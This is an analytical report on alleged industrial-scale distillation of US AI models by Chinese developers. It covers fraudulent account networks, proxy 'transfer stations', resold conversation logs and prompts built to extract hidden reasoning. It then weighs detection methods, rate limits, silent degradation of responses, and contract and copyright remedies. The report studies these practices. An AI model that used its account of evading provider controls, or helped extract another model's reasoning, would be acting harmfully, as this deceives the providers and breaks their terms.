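Apart from the summaries of reasoning, little is public about how providers alter responses. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that in some sessions the API silently adds definitions of made-up tools to the model's instructions. A distiller who recorded such a session might train its student to use tools that do not exist, but Libon and colleagues report no measurement of this effect.

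The US government now recommends secretly altering outputs more generally. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI urge US developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the distiller gains less from the data. The agencies list this as one of three immediate actions, along with better detection and information sharing between companies.

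According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder about the change, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. But the provider would tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes that affect them.

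The experiments suggest that the gentler options will achieve little. Varying the style resembles Jiang's paraphrasing, which had no clear effect on student models. A different correct solution may teach them just as well. The evidence for shallower reasoning is better, since the methods of Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both probably work partly by leaving out steps, but this change is also the most likely to harm the customer.

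Providers may not be able to keep the changes secret for long either. The agencies report that Chinese distillers test the quality of the outputs they receive to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A distiller with several accounts can send the same maths or programming problems through each and compare the results. Changes are harder to detect in open-ended writing, where quality is harder to measure.

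The best argument for silently altering outputs is that a distiller who is banned knows at once that it needs a new account, while one who doesn't notice the alteration keeps paying for inferior data. A distiller who suspects it has to spend more on checking. Silent alteration could therefore be worthwhile even if the altered text harms a student model only slightly.

### Customers whom the provider wrongly suspects

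A provider cannot alter only distillers' responses, because it doesn't know for certain who they are. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100,000 business accounts and 500 of them belong to distillers. If its detector flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else, the provider will give worse answers to 450 distillers and 995 honest customers, so more than two-thirds of the affected accounts will belong to honest customers. The same problem arises whenever distillers are a small minority.

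SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or a team running benchmarks can look a lot like a distillation campaign. Hidden changes to outputs also do the most damage to these customers. A company might reject a model after testing a degraded version, or build a product on shallower reasoning than it paid for. If the provider banned the account instead, the company would at least know that something was wrong and could appeal.

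The harm to honest customers depends on the change. They lose little from a different style, as long as the paraphraser doesn't break any code. Wrong answers can do more harm, since a customer may rely on a false dosage or a faulty calculation. Jiang's results also suggest that wrong answers do little to protect maths or programming. The advisory's suggestions, as SecureWorld reports them, do not include deliberate errors.

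The exception for researchers and evaluators helps only those the provider knows about. An independent researcher using an ordinary account, perhaps to see how the model responds to customers, could send thousands of similar prompts and receive altered answers. Since September, any heavy user who gets a poor response from a US model has had reason to wonder whether the provider made it worse on purpose.

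## The accusations against Chinese developers and the access routes they describe

The advisory in which US agencies recommended altering responses also accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. By then, American companies and officials had been making similar accusations for 20 months, some with much more evidence than others.

### January 2025 to September 2026

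In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He said OpenAI had the evidence but, as Fortune (2025) noted, he gave no details.

In a 12 February 2026 letter to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers to get around its controls. On the same day, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

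Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the activity to them using IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Anthropic said it used the metadata to trace DeepSeek's requests to particular researchers and to match Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's published product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

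This is much better evidence than Sacks offered, because Anthropic runs the servers and sees the requests. But Anthropic has not published the underlying data, so the public cannot check how it matched accounts to companies. Its records also show only who collected Claude's answers. It usually has to infer whether a company trained on them from the kind of requests the company sent.

The US government made its own accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, mostly by Chinese actors. He also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

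In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* mentions the White House's accusation but gives no evidence for it.

In the joint advisory that followed on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its list includes all of the agencies' six except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

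The table gives the main allegations. The exchange counts are all Anthropic's, and the StepFun entry comes from the advisory.

| Company | Published | Period of activity | Exchanges | Capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Feb 2026 | not given | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Moonshot | Feb 2026 | not given | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
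| MiniMax | Feb 2026 | not given | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April – 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | agent reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | Sept 2026 | May – July 2026 | over 151 million | reasoning traces, agent work, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Sept 2026 | May – July 2026 | over 23 million | reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | Sept 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces |
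| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Sept 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces, grading, data cleaning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Sept 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | coding sessions, grading, rebuilt software environments |
| StepFun | Sept 2026 | late 2025 – early 2026 | not given | coding, agent work |

### How to read the counts

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, describes Anthropic's February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Nobody has independently verified the September figures either. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since cheaper rivals could take its customers.

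The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together, and they are hard to reconcile. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If Alibaba kept to that rate from the beginning of May to 5 June, it would have made about 23 million exchanges in that period and the other 128 million in the following eight weeks. That would be 2.3 million a day, which is possible given the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

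Not every exchange produced an answer for a student model to copy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build its own training systems, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its count of exchanges excludes that work. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much these companies used Claude than of how much training data they obtained.

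### Problems in the joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI list the US models that each company allegedly distilled and the skills it wanted, but they publish no traffic records and few figures for individual companies. Their only figure for Z.AI is a rough one, billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies may have evidence that they cannot release, but their entry for DeepSeek does not fit the public release dates.

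According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after both releases.

But DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of both models, and these could have used later data. For each US model, the table shows the first DeepSeek version that could plausibly have been trained on that model's outputs.

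| US model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek version it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 experimental version, September 2025 |
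| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, these later versions can therefore explain why the list includes models from 2025, but not the dates that the agencies give. DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic released it only at the end of September. The agencies probably used "R1 and V3" as names for two families of models and ended the period too early. The entry for MiniMax needs a similar reading, because Gemini 3 Pro supposedly helped to improve M2 but came out a few weeks after that model's first version.

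The list also does little to support the best-known accusation, that the original R1 learned to reason from an American model. It includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available early enough to be used for R1, but neither is a reasoning model. It doesn't include o1, the model whose hidden reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting. Its absence doesn't rule out the accusation, but the advisory adds almost nothing to what Sacks said in 2025.

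The entry for Moonshot raises other doubts. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so Moonshot did not need a false account to train on its output. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it mentions Fable only in the case of Zhipu, which tried to extract the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Anthropic may have left something out, but it is the company best placed to confirm the claim about Kimi K3, and it did not do so in its most detailed report.

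The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right that the figure is not the full cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had said in its technical report that it covered only the final training and excluded earlier research.

The broadest accusation is that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development. The accusers infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but Just Security points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model.

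These errors make the advisory poor evidence about which US model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't make the general accusation false. Anthropic's account of large-scale collection in 2026 doesn't depend on the advisory, and the agencies' description of the access routes agrees with Anthropic's.

### What the companies and the Chinese government reply

The companies have said very little about the accusations. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer questions about the advisory. Alibaba has denied an allegation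 about supplying chips, which SCSP notes was a separate matter.

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It also objected to the "broad geographical restrictions" in US companies' terms and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The ministry did not address the alleged false accounts and stolen payment cards, which are the hardest parts of the accusation to defend as normal practice.

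The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, saying that US companies' own reports show them extensively distilling Chinese models. A possible example is Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines used several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling. Guha and colleagues likewise trained their student models on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

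The counter-charge is fair about the technique, since Americans who train on Chinese models' answers are doing what Chinese developers do with Claude's. The access differs because Moonshot and Alibaba published the weights of these two models, so an American company could run them on its own computers without hiding who it was. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and its terms forbid this use.

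Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. This affects how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not whether their accusations are true.

### Accounts, subscriptions and cloud services

To collect Claude's answers, a Chinese developer has to get around Anthropic's ban on customers in China. The simplest way is to open accounts under false identities. Anthropic describes networks that create thousands of accounts with disposable email addresses and fake or stolen payment cards, and connect through home internet addresses in other countries. Some also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

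Spreading requests over many accounts also makes each account look more ordinary. Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. But at the campaign's later peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. Each account averaged roughly one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, too many for a programmer to sustain by hand.

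The agencies also report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so someone who uses it to its limit pays much less than an API customer for the same amount of text. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the companies spread their requests across pools of these accounts to stay within each account's limits.

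A developer can use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models indirectly, through large cloud companies that resell them or aggregators that offer many companies' models through a single API. Both are normal businesses with mostly honest customers, but some aggregators automatically remove information about the user before passing a request on, so the company that made the model knows less about who sent it. According to Help Net Security, the Chinese companies' central systems send requests through whichever API, cloud or aggregator is available and has unused quota.

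### Transfer stations and their other customers

A transfer station is a proxy that resells access to US models. The customer sends a request to the station, which forwards it through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the station's account and internet address, not the customer's. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* explains that the customer can pay by a local method and needs neither a foreign payment card nor software to disguise their location. For the customer, this is very similar to using an ordinary aggregator. The main difference is that an aggregator has agreements with the developers whose models it offers, while a transfer station exists to evade their restrictions.

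Other businesses supply the stations. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes companies that register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and handle payments. When a provider asks for proof of identity, some intermediaries supply forged documents, and agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the check in person. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also mentions resellers of unused quotas and notes that parts of this trade exploit the people who provide their biometric data.

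Many of the stations' customers are not involved in distillation, including Chinese programmers who want to use Claude for their work but have no legal way to buy it. One blocked user, writing in the LessWrong discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, says that Anthropic's action against people who disguise their location left relay services as their only way to use the best models. The user admits to being frustrated with Anthropic, and one person's account is weak evidence of how common this is. Low prices also attract customers, and another participant in the discussion wondered how many of them would pay the full price if they could.

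Anthropic's September report describes customers with worse motives. A Chinese app studio used reseller accounts to run more than 4,700 artificial personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. One relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Another platform gave dozens of life scientists access from countries Anthropic does not serve.

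A distiller is hard to identify from the account it used when a proxy network mixes requests from several customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation with other customers' requests. It also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a pool of accounts that Alibaba was using. Anthropic could therefore be right that a network carried distillation traffic but attribute some of it to the wrong company. SCSP also notes that a relay's existence does not prove that every customer is distilling.

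### Other people's conversations

A transfer station can keep a copy of every request and answer it handles. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access* reports that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that some stations collect these conversations and resell them as training data. The income helps them keep their prices low. Anthropic says that users often don't know about this, but the blocked user on LessWrong describes the practice as an unspoken bargain that customers understand and accept.

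Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors for its distillation work. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also have built it to make money by reselling access.

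Companies can also collect conversations from their own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says that DeepSeek did the same with selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude. Many of these sessions came from a free trial of a new model, which Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered partly to collect them.

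Real conversations are valuable because good prompts are scarce, as Lambert said. A programmer fixing software with an AI model supplies a realistic task, the relevant code and a series of corrections, all of which a distiller would otherwise have to invent.

The programmer may also submit material that the company never meant to share. The sessions that Xiaomi ran through Claude contained names, contact details and corporate data from hundreds of users. A Kimi user whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot sent the footage to an American company, probably without the user's knowledge. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

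Buying transcripts is the hardest of these routes for a provider to close. As Tom's Hardware notes, the logs can come from legitimate accounts whose owners used the model normally and had no part in the sale. The buyer sends the provider no requests, so the provider has no unusual traffic to detect or account to ban.

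## Rate limits, identity checks and detection of extraction

Anyone who doesn't buy transcripts of a US model's answers has to collect them through an account with the provider or a reseller. The provider can restrict who opens an account and how much each account uses the model, and it can close accounts that look suspicious.

### Limits on each account

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens that one account can use in a given period. Providers need such limits anyway to share out their computing capacity. A limit applies to the account and not to the person behind it, so a distiller can get around it by opening more accounts. The number it needs is

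accounts = total exchanges / (daily limit × days)

The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges. If each account were limited to 100 exchanges a day, a distiller would need 16,000,000 / (100 × 60), or about 2,700 accounts, to make that many in 60 days. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts. The table gives the number of accounts needed over 60 days under other limits. It also covers the 59,000 requests that Muennighoff and colleagues sent to Gemini and the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September.

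| Daily limit per account | 59,000 exchanges | 16 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 27,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,700 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 270 | 2,500 |

A rate limit would have to be below about 11 exchanges per account per day to stop 24,000 accounts from collecting 16 million exchanges in 60 days. A programmer working with an agent could reach that limit in minutes, because the agent may send a new request after every file it reads. Customers want to use models more, and Anthropic has announced higher limits for Claude along with a deal for more computing capacity.

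Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba give an ordinary-looking average of 26 exchanges per account per day (28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45)), but actual use may have been much more concentrated. The average assumes that every account was open for all 45 days, when Anthropic was closing accounts and new ones were replacing them. If a typical account lasted only five days, it made about 230 exchanges a day. Some accounts may also have made most of the exchanges. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total, but Moonshot made its 3.4 million through "hundreds" of accounts, which must therefore have averaged at least 3,400 each. A daily limit would slow such accounts down, but the distiller could spread its exchanges over more accounts, so the limit's effect depends on how cheaply the distiller can get new ones.

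### Bans by country and by owner

A provider can enforce a country ban by checking a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card. These checks cover only whoever contacts the provider directly, so a transfer station with foreign accounts can pass them and relay requests from a customer in China. The ban mostly affects people who obey it, including Chinese programmers with no interest in distillation. It also doesn't stop distillers in other countries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes extraction attempts against Gemini to researchers and private companies around the world.

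Companies could also get around a country ban through subsidiaries. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies obtained US technology through subsidiaries in Singapore. Anthropic responded in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, which bans organisations that companies in unsupported regions control through ownership, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation in which such companies hold more than 50%, directly or indirectly.

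Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms covers indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns all of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a German design studio, the studio loses access to Claude even if it has never trained a model. Anthropic also gives up revenue, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Anthropic's main stated concern was military and intelligence use, but it also cited distillation.

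An ownership ban stops companies that buy Claude under their real names, but a shell company with no visible link to its owner can carry on, as can people who open accounts with false identities. The ban had been in force for more than seven months when the Alibaba campaign began.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Identity checks are meant to make false accounts harder to open. They also require honest customers to give up some privacy and time, and exclude people who lack the right documents. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups. Distillers had exploited these most often, probably because they offer lower prices or fewer restrictions.

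As described earlier, intermediaries supply forged documents and recruit people to complete identity checks in person. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that people were using automated registration and pooled accounts to evade sign-up checks and bans.

An identity check can still be useful if it makes each account more expensive. If a false identity costs a distiller 50 dollars, the 2,700 accounts in the first calculation would cost 135,000 dollars, a small addition to the 3 to 8 million dollars the text itself might cost. But 24,000 accounts would cost 1.2 million dollars, which a distiller would notice. Identity checks therefore work better when the provider also closes false accounts quickly, because the distiller has to keep paying for new ones.

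The strictest option is for the provider to release a model only to organisations it has vetted. With 50 customers, its staff can learn what each one does and ask about unusual requests. But everyone else goes without the model, and the provider loses most of its possible sales. This restriction makes more sense for a model with dangerous cyberattack skills than for one that a company wants to sell to every programmer. Vetting can also fail, since distillers have exploited security research programmes to gain access. They may also steal an approved customer's API key.

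### What detection looks for

Providers can monitor how an account is used once it is open. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for several signs of extraction, which Help Net Security lists. All of these signs can have innocent explanations.

| Signal | Possible sign of distillation | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous use with no idle periods | A program is collecting answers | Overnight jobs, or staff in several time zones |
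| A new subscription immediately at its maximum | Someone opened it for a campaign | A team has a deadline |
| Unusually heavy use for the type of subscription | Several people or programs share it | A programmer runs several agents |
| Coordinated behaviour across many accounts | One operator controls them all | A company pays for its employees' accounts |
| Sudden changes in identifying information | Requests are moving through a new proxy | The customer is travelling |

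A single extraction request can look innocent. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A bank might well send this prompt. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

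Anthropic also uses classifiers, models that sort requests into categories, to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A maths teacher might ask for the same thing, so a flagged request is stronger evidence of extraction when the provider combines it with the account's other behaviour.

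The campaign against Gemini that Google reported in February was probably easier to recognise, because its prompts told Gemini that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the user's language. Few ordinary customers care what language a model uses in reasoning they can't read. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning. But it does not report how many prompts got a useful answer before the attack was recognised, or how many honest customers the systems flagged.

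### False positives among millions of customers

The earlier example of altered responses, in which most of the affected accounts belonged to honest customers, is a case of the base-rate problem. A formula shows how accurate a detector would have to be to avoid it. Let π be the share of accounts that belong to distillers, t the share of distillers that the detector flags, and f the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

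P(distiller | flagged) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to distillers, so π is 0.0025. A detector that catches 90% of distillers (t = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers (f = 0.01) would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers. Only about 18% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. Reviewing each flagged account for 15 minutes would take more than 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's work.

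For 95% of the flagged accounts to belong to distillers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 8,400. A second test could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 20,250 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers would fail both tests. If the provider flagged only those accounts, 95% of them would belong to distillers, but it would miss 19% of all distillers.

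The two tests' mistakes are probably not independent, because honest customers who fail one often fail the other. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so volume alone does not establish malicious use. A company that runs agents overnight and pays for 500 employees with one card would trigger at least two of these signals. If 30% of the honest customers who failed the first test also failed the second, nearly 30,000 of them would remain on the list, and only 40% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

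A better approach is to look for evidence that connects accounts, such as the same unusual prompt arriving from hundreds of them. Honest customers rarely produce this pattern, but some do. A university class working on one assignment would send many similar prompts, and a company might build one prompt into software that thousands of people use. If the provider mistakes such a group for an extraction campaign, it can cut off hundreds of people at once.

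### What one provider can see

A distiller can also spread its requests over several providers. Suppose it opens 300 accounts at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all through the same 30 internet addresses. Each company sees ten accounts per address, which could be a small office. If the companies shared their data, they would see 30 accounts per address and the same pattern at all three. Requests that arrive through clouds and aggregators are even harder to trace.

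Companies can connect these fragments by sharing internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, as Help Net Security explains. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms. Little is public about what they have shared since or how many accounts they have closed as a result.

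The companies are competitors, so sharing customer information can create legal problems. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to make it easier for US developers to share information about threats. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules hinder this, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. A draft House bill and a report by the House committee on China both favour a government-supported sharing centre, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The September advisory also calls for cooperation between model developers, cloud providers and aggregators, but SecureWorld points out that it names nobody to organise this and does not specify what legal protection the companies would need.

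Sharing indicators can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a startup's IP address as suspicious and the others block it, the startup could lose access to all the leading US models at once. It would be safer for each provider to investigate a shared indicator before acting on it, although this gives a distiller more time.

### Transcripts from legitimate accounts

None of these controls stops a distiller from buying conversations that other customers had through legitimate accounts. If 1,000 programmers each made 26 exchanges a day for 250 working days a year, they would produce 6.5 million exchanges, nearly twice Moonshot's total in the February report.

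The buyer can't choose the prompts, and the transcripts contain only the summaries and answers that a normal customer sees. A developer that wants realistic programming work may not mind, but one that needs solutions to its own physics problems would have to pay someone to ask for them, which creates traffic that the provider could notice. A transfer station that sells its customers' conversations is also easier to catch, because it still has to send every request through its pool of accounts.

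### Whether extraction has fallen

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a large fall in extracted reasoning tokens. This is the best evidence that controls have helped, although it is the company's own measurement and doesn't separate the effects of detection and faster bans from those of the restrictions on encrypted reasoning. It also covers only reasoning, so distillers may be collecting as many answers and as much code as before.

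Earlier evidence is less encouraging. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek's activity continued in a different form when OpenAI tried to stop it. The Alibaba campaign began about two weeks after Bloomberg reported that the three US companies were sharing information. Music Business Worldwide reports that the campaign produced nearly twice as many exchanges as the three February campaigns combined. The controls did not prevent large-scale collection, but there might have been even more without them, and part of the increase may come from Anthropic getting better at detecting it.

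A provider can also detect a campaign without stopping it in time. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax still made more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic does not say how many of them took place before it discovered the campaign.

To judge these controls, outsiders would need to know how many exchanges a typical distiller completes before losing an account, and how many honest customers lose theirs by mistake. The providers have published neither figure. They also can't count the campaigns they miss, but grey-market prices offer some independent evidence. If the controls made accounts scarce, transfer stations should charge more. According to SecureWorld, the agencies still described them in September 2026 as reselling access at a fraction of the official price. That suggests accounts were still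 easy to get, although stolen payment cards and the sale of customers' conversations also keep prices low.

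## Terms of service and the law

When a provider closes a distiller's accounts, the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected. A provider that wants compensation, or wants the distiller to stop using those answers, has to sue or persuade a government to impose penalties.

### What the terms forbid and whom they bind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Google barred Gemini API customers from developing models that compete with that service. Anthropic's commercial terms were broader, barring customers from building any competing product or service as well as from training competing models.

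All of these clauses depend on what counts as competing. A company that trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers has clearly broken Anthropic's terms. The small PDF converter in Lambert's example, trained on GPT's output, is harder to judge because OpenAI's models can also convert PDFs, but few people would buy the converter as a substitute for ChatGPT.

The terms bind whoever accepted them, normally the account holder. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, did not have to accept OpenAI's terms to download ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. A company that buys conversations from a transfer station has no agreement with the provider. The provider could sue the buyer for inducing the station to break its agreement, but it would have to show that the buyer knew of that agreement and caused the breach.

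### Contract

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider has to prove that the customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance is easy to show if the customer ticked a box when opening the account. Breach is harder, because the provider has to show that its model's answers were used to train a particular model. Loss may be harder still, because the distiller paid for the text, perhaps millions of dollars, and the provider would have to show which later sales it lost to the student model.

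Even a provider that proves all of this may lose in the United States, because contract claims there rest on state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 an appeals court enforced a licence that stopped a buyer from reselling telephone listings, although nobody can own copyright in a telephone listing. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius had hidden a pattern of apostrophes in its transcriptions and found the same pattern in Google's search results. But Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode its terms of service. A provider suing a distiller would be in much the same position as Genius, because it would have good evidence of copying but wouldn't own copyright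 in what was copied.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) think the trend in such cases is against the providers. They expect clauses against competition to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses, and they consider this mostly good because the terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that include many unenforceable ones.

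### Copyright

A copyright claimant has to own the copyright and show that the defendant copied the work's original expression. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture his software had generated. Claude's answers therefore probably have no copyright owner. Henderson and Lemley add that several providers disclaim ownership of their models' output or assign any rights in it to the user. If a court did find a copyright in the answers, it could well belong to the distiller, who is the user.

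Copyright in the model's weights doesn't help the provider either, because a distiller never copies them. Henderson and Lemley also think a court might treat weights as purely functional, and so not protected.

Another federal statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. The encrypted reasoning blocks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send to customers are locked, but the text inside them was written by a machine, so it is probably not copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley expect this statute to offer limited recourse.

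### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An owner who sues has to show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. Weights and training methods fit this definition well, but a distiller doesn't obtain them. It collects the model's ordinary answers, which fit poorly because the provider sells them to anyone who opens an account.

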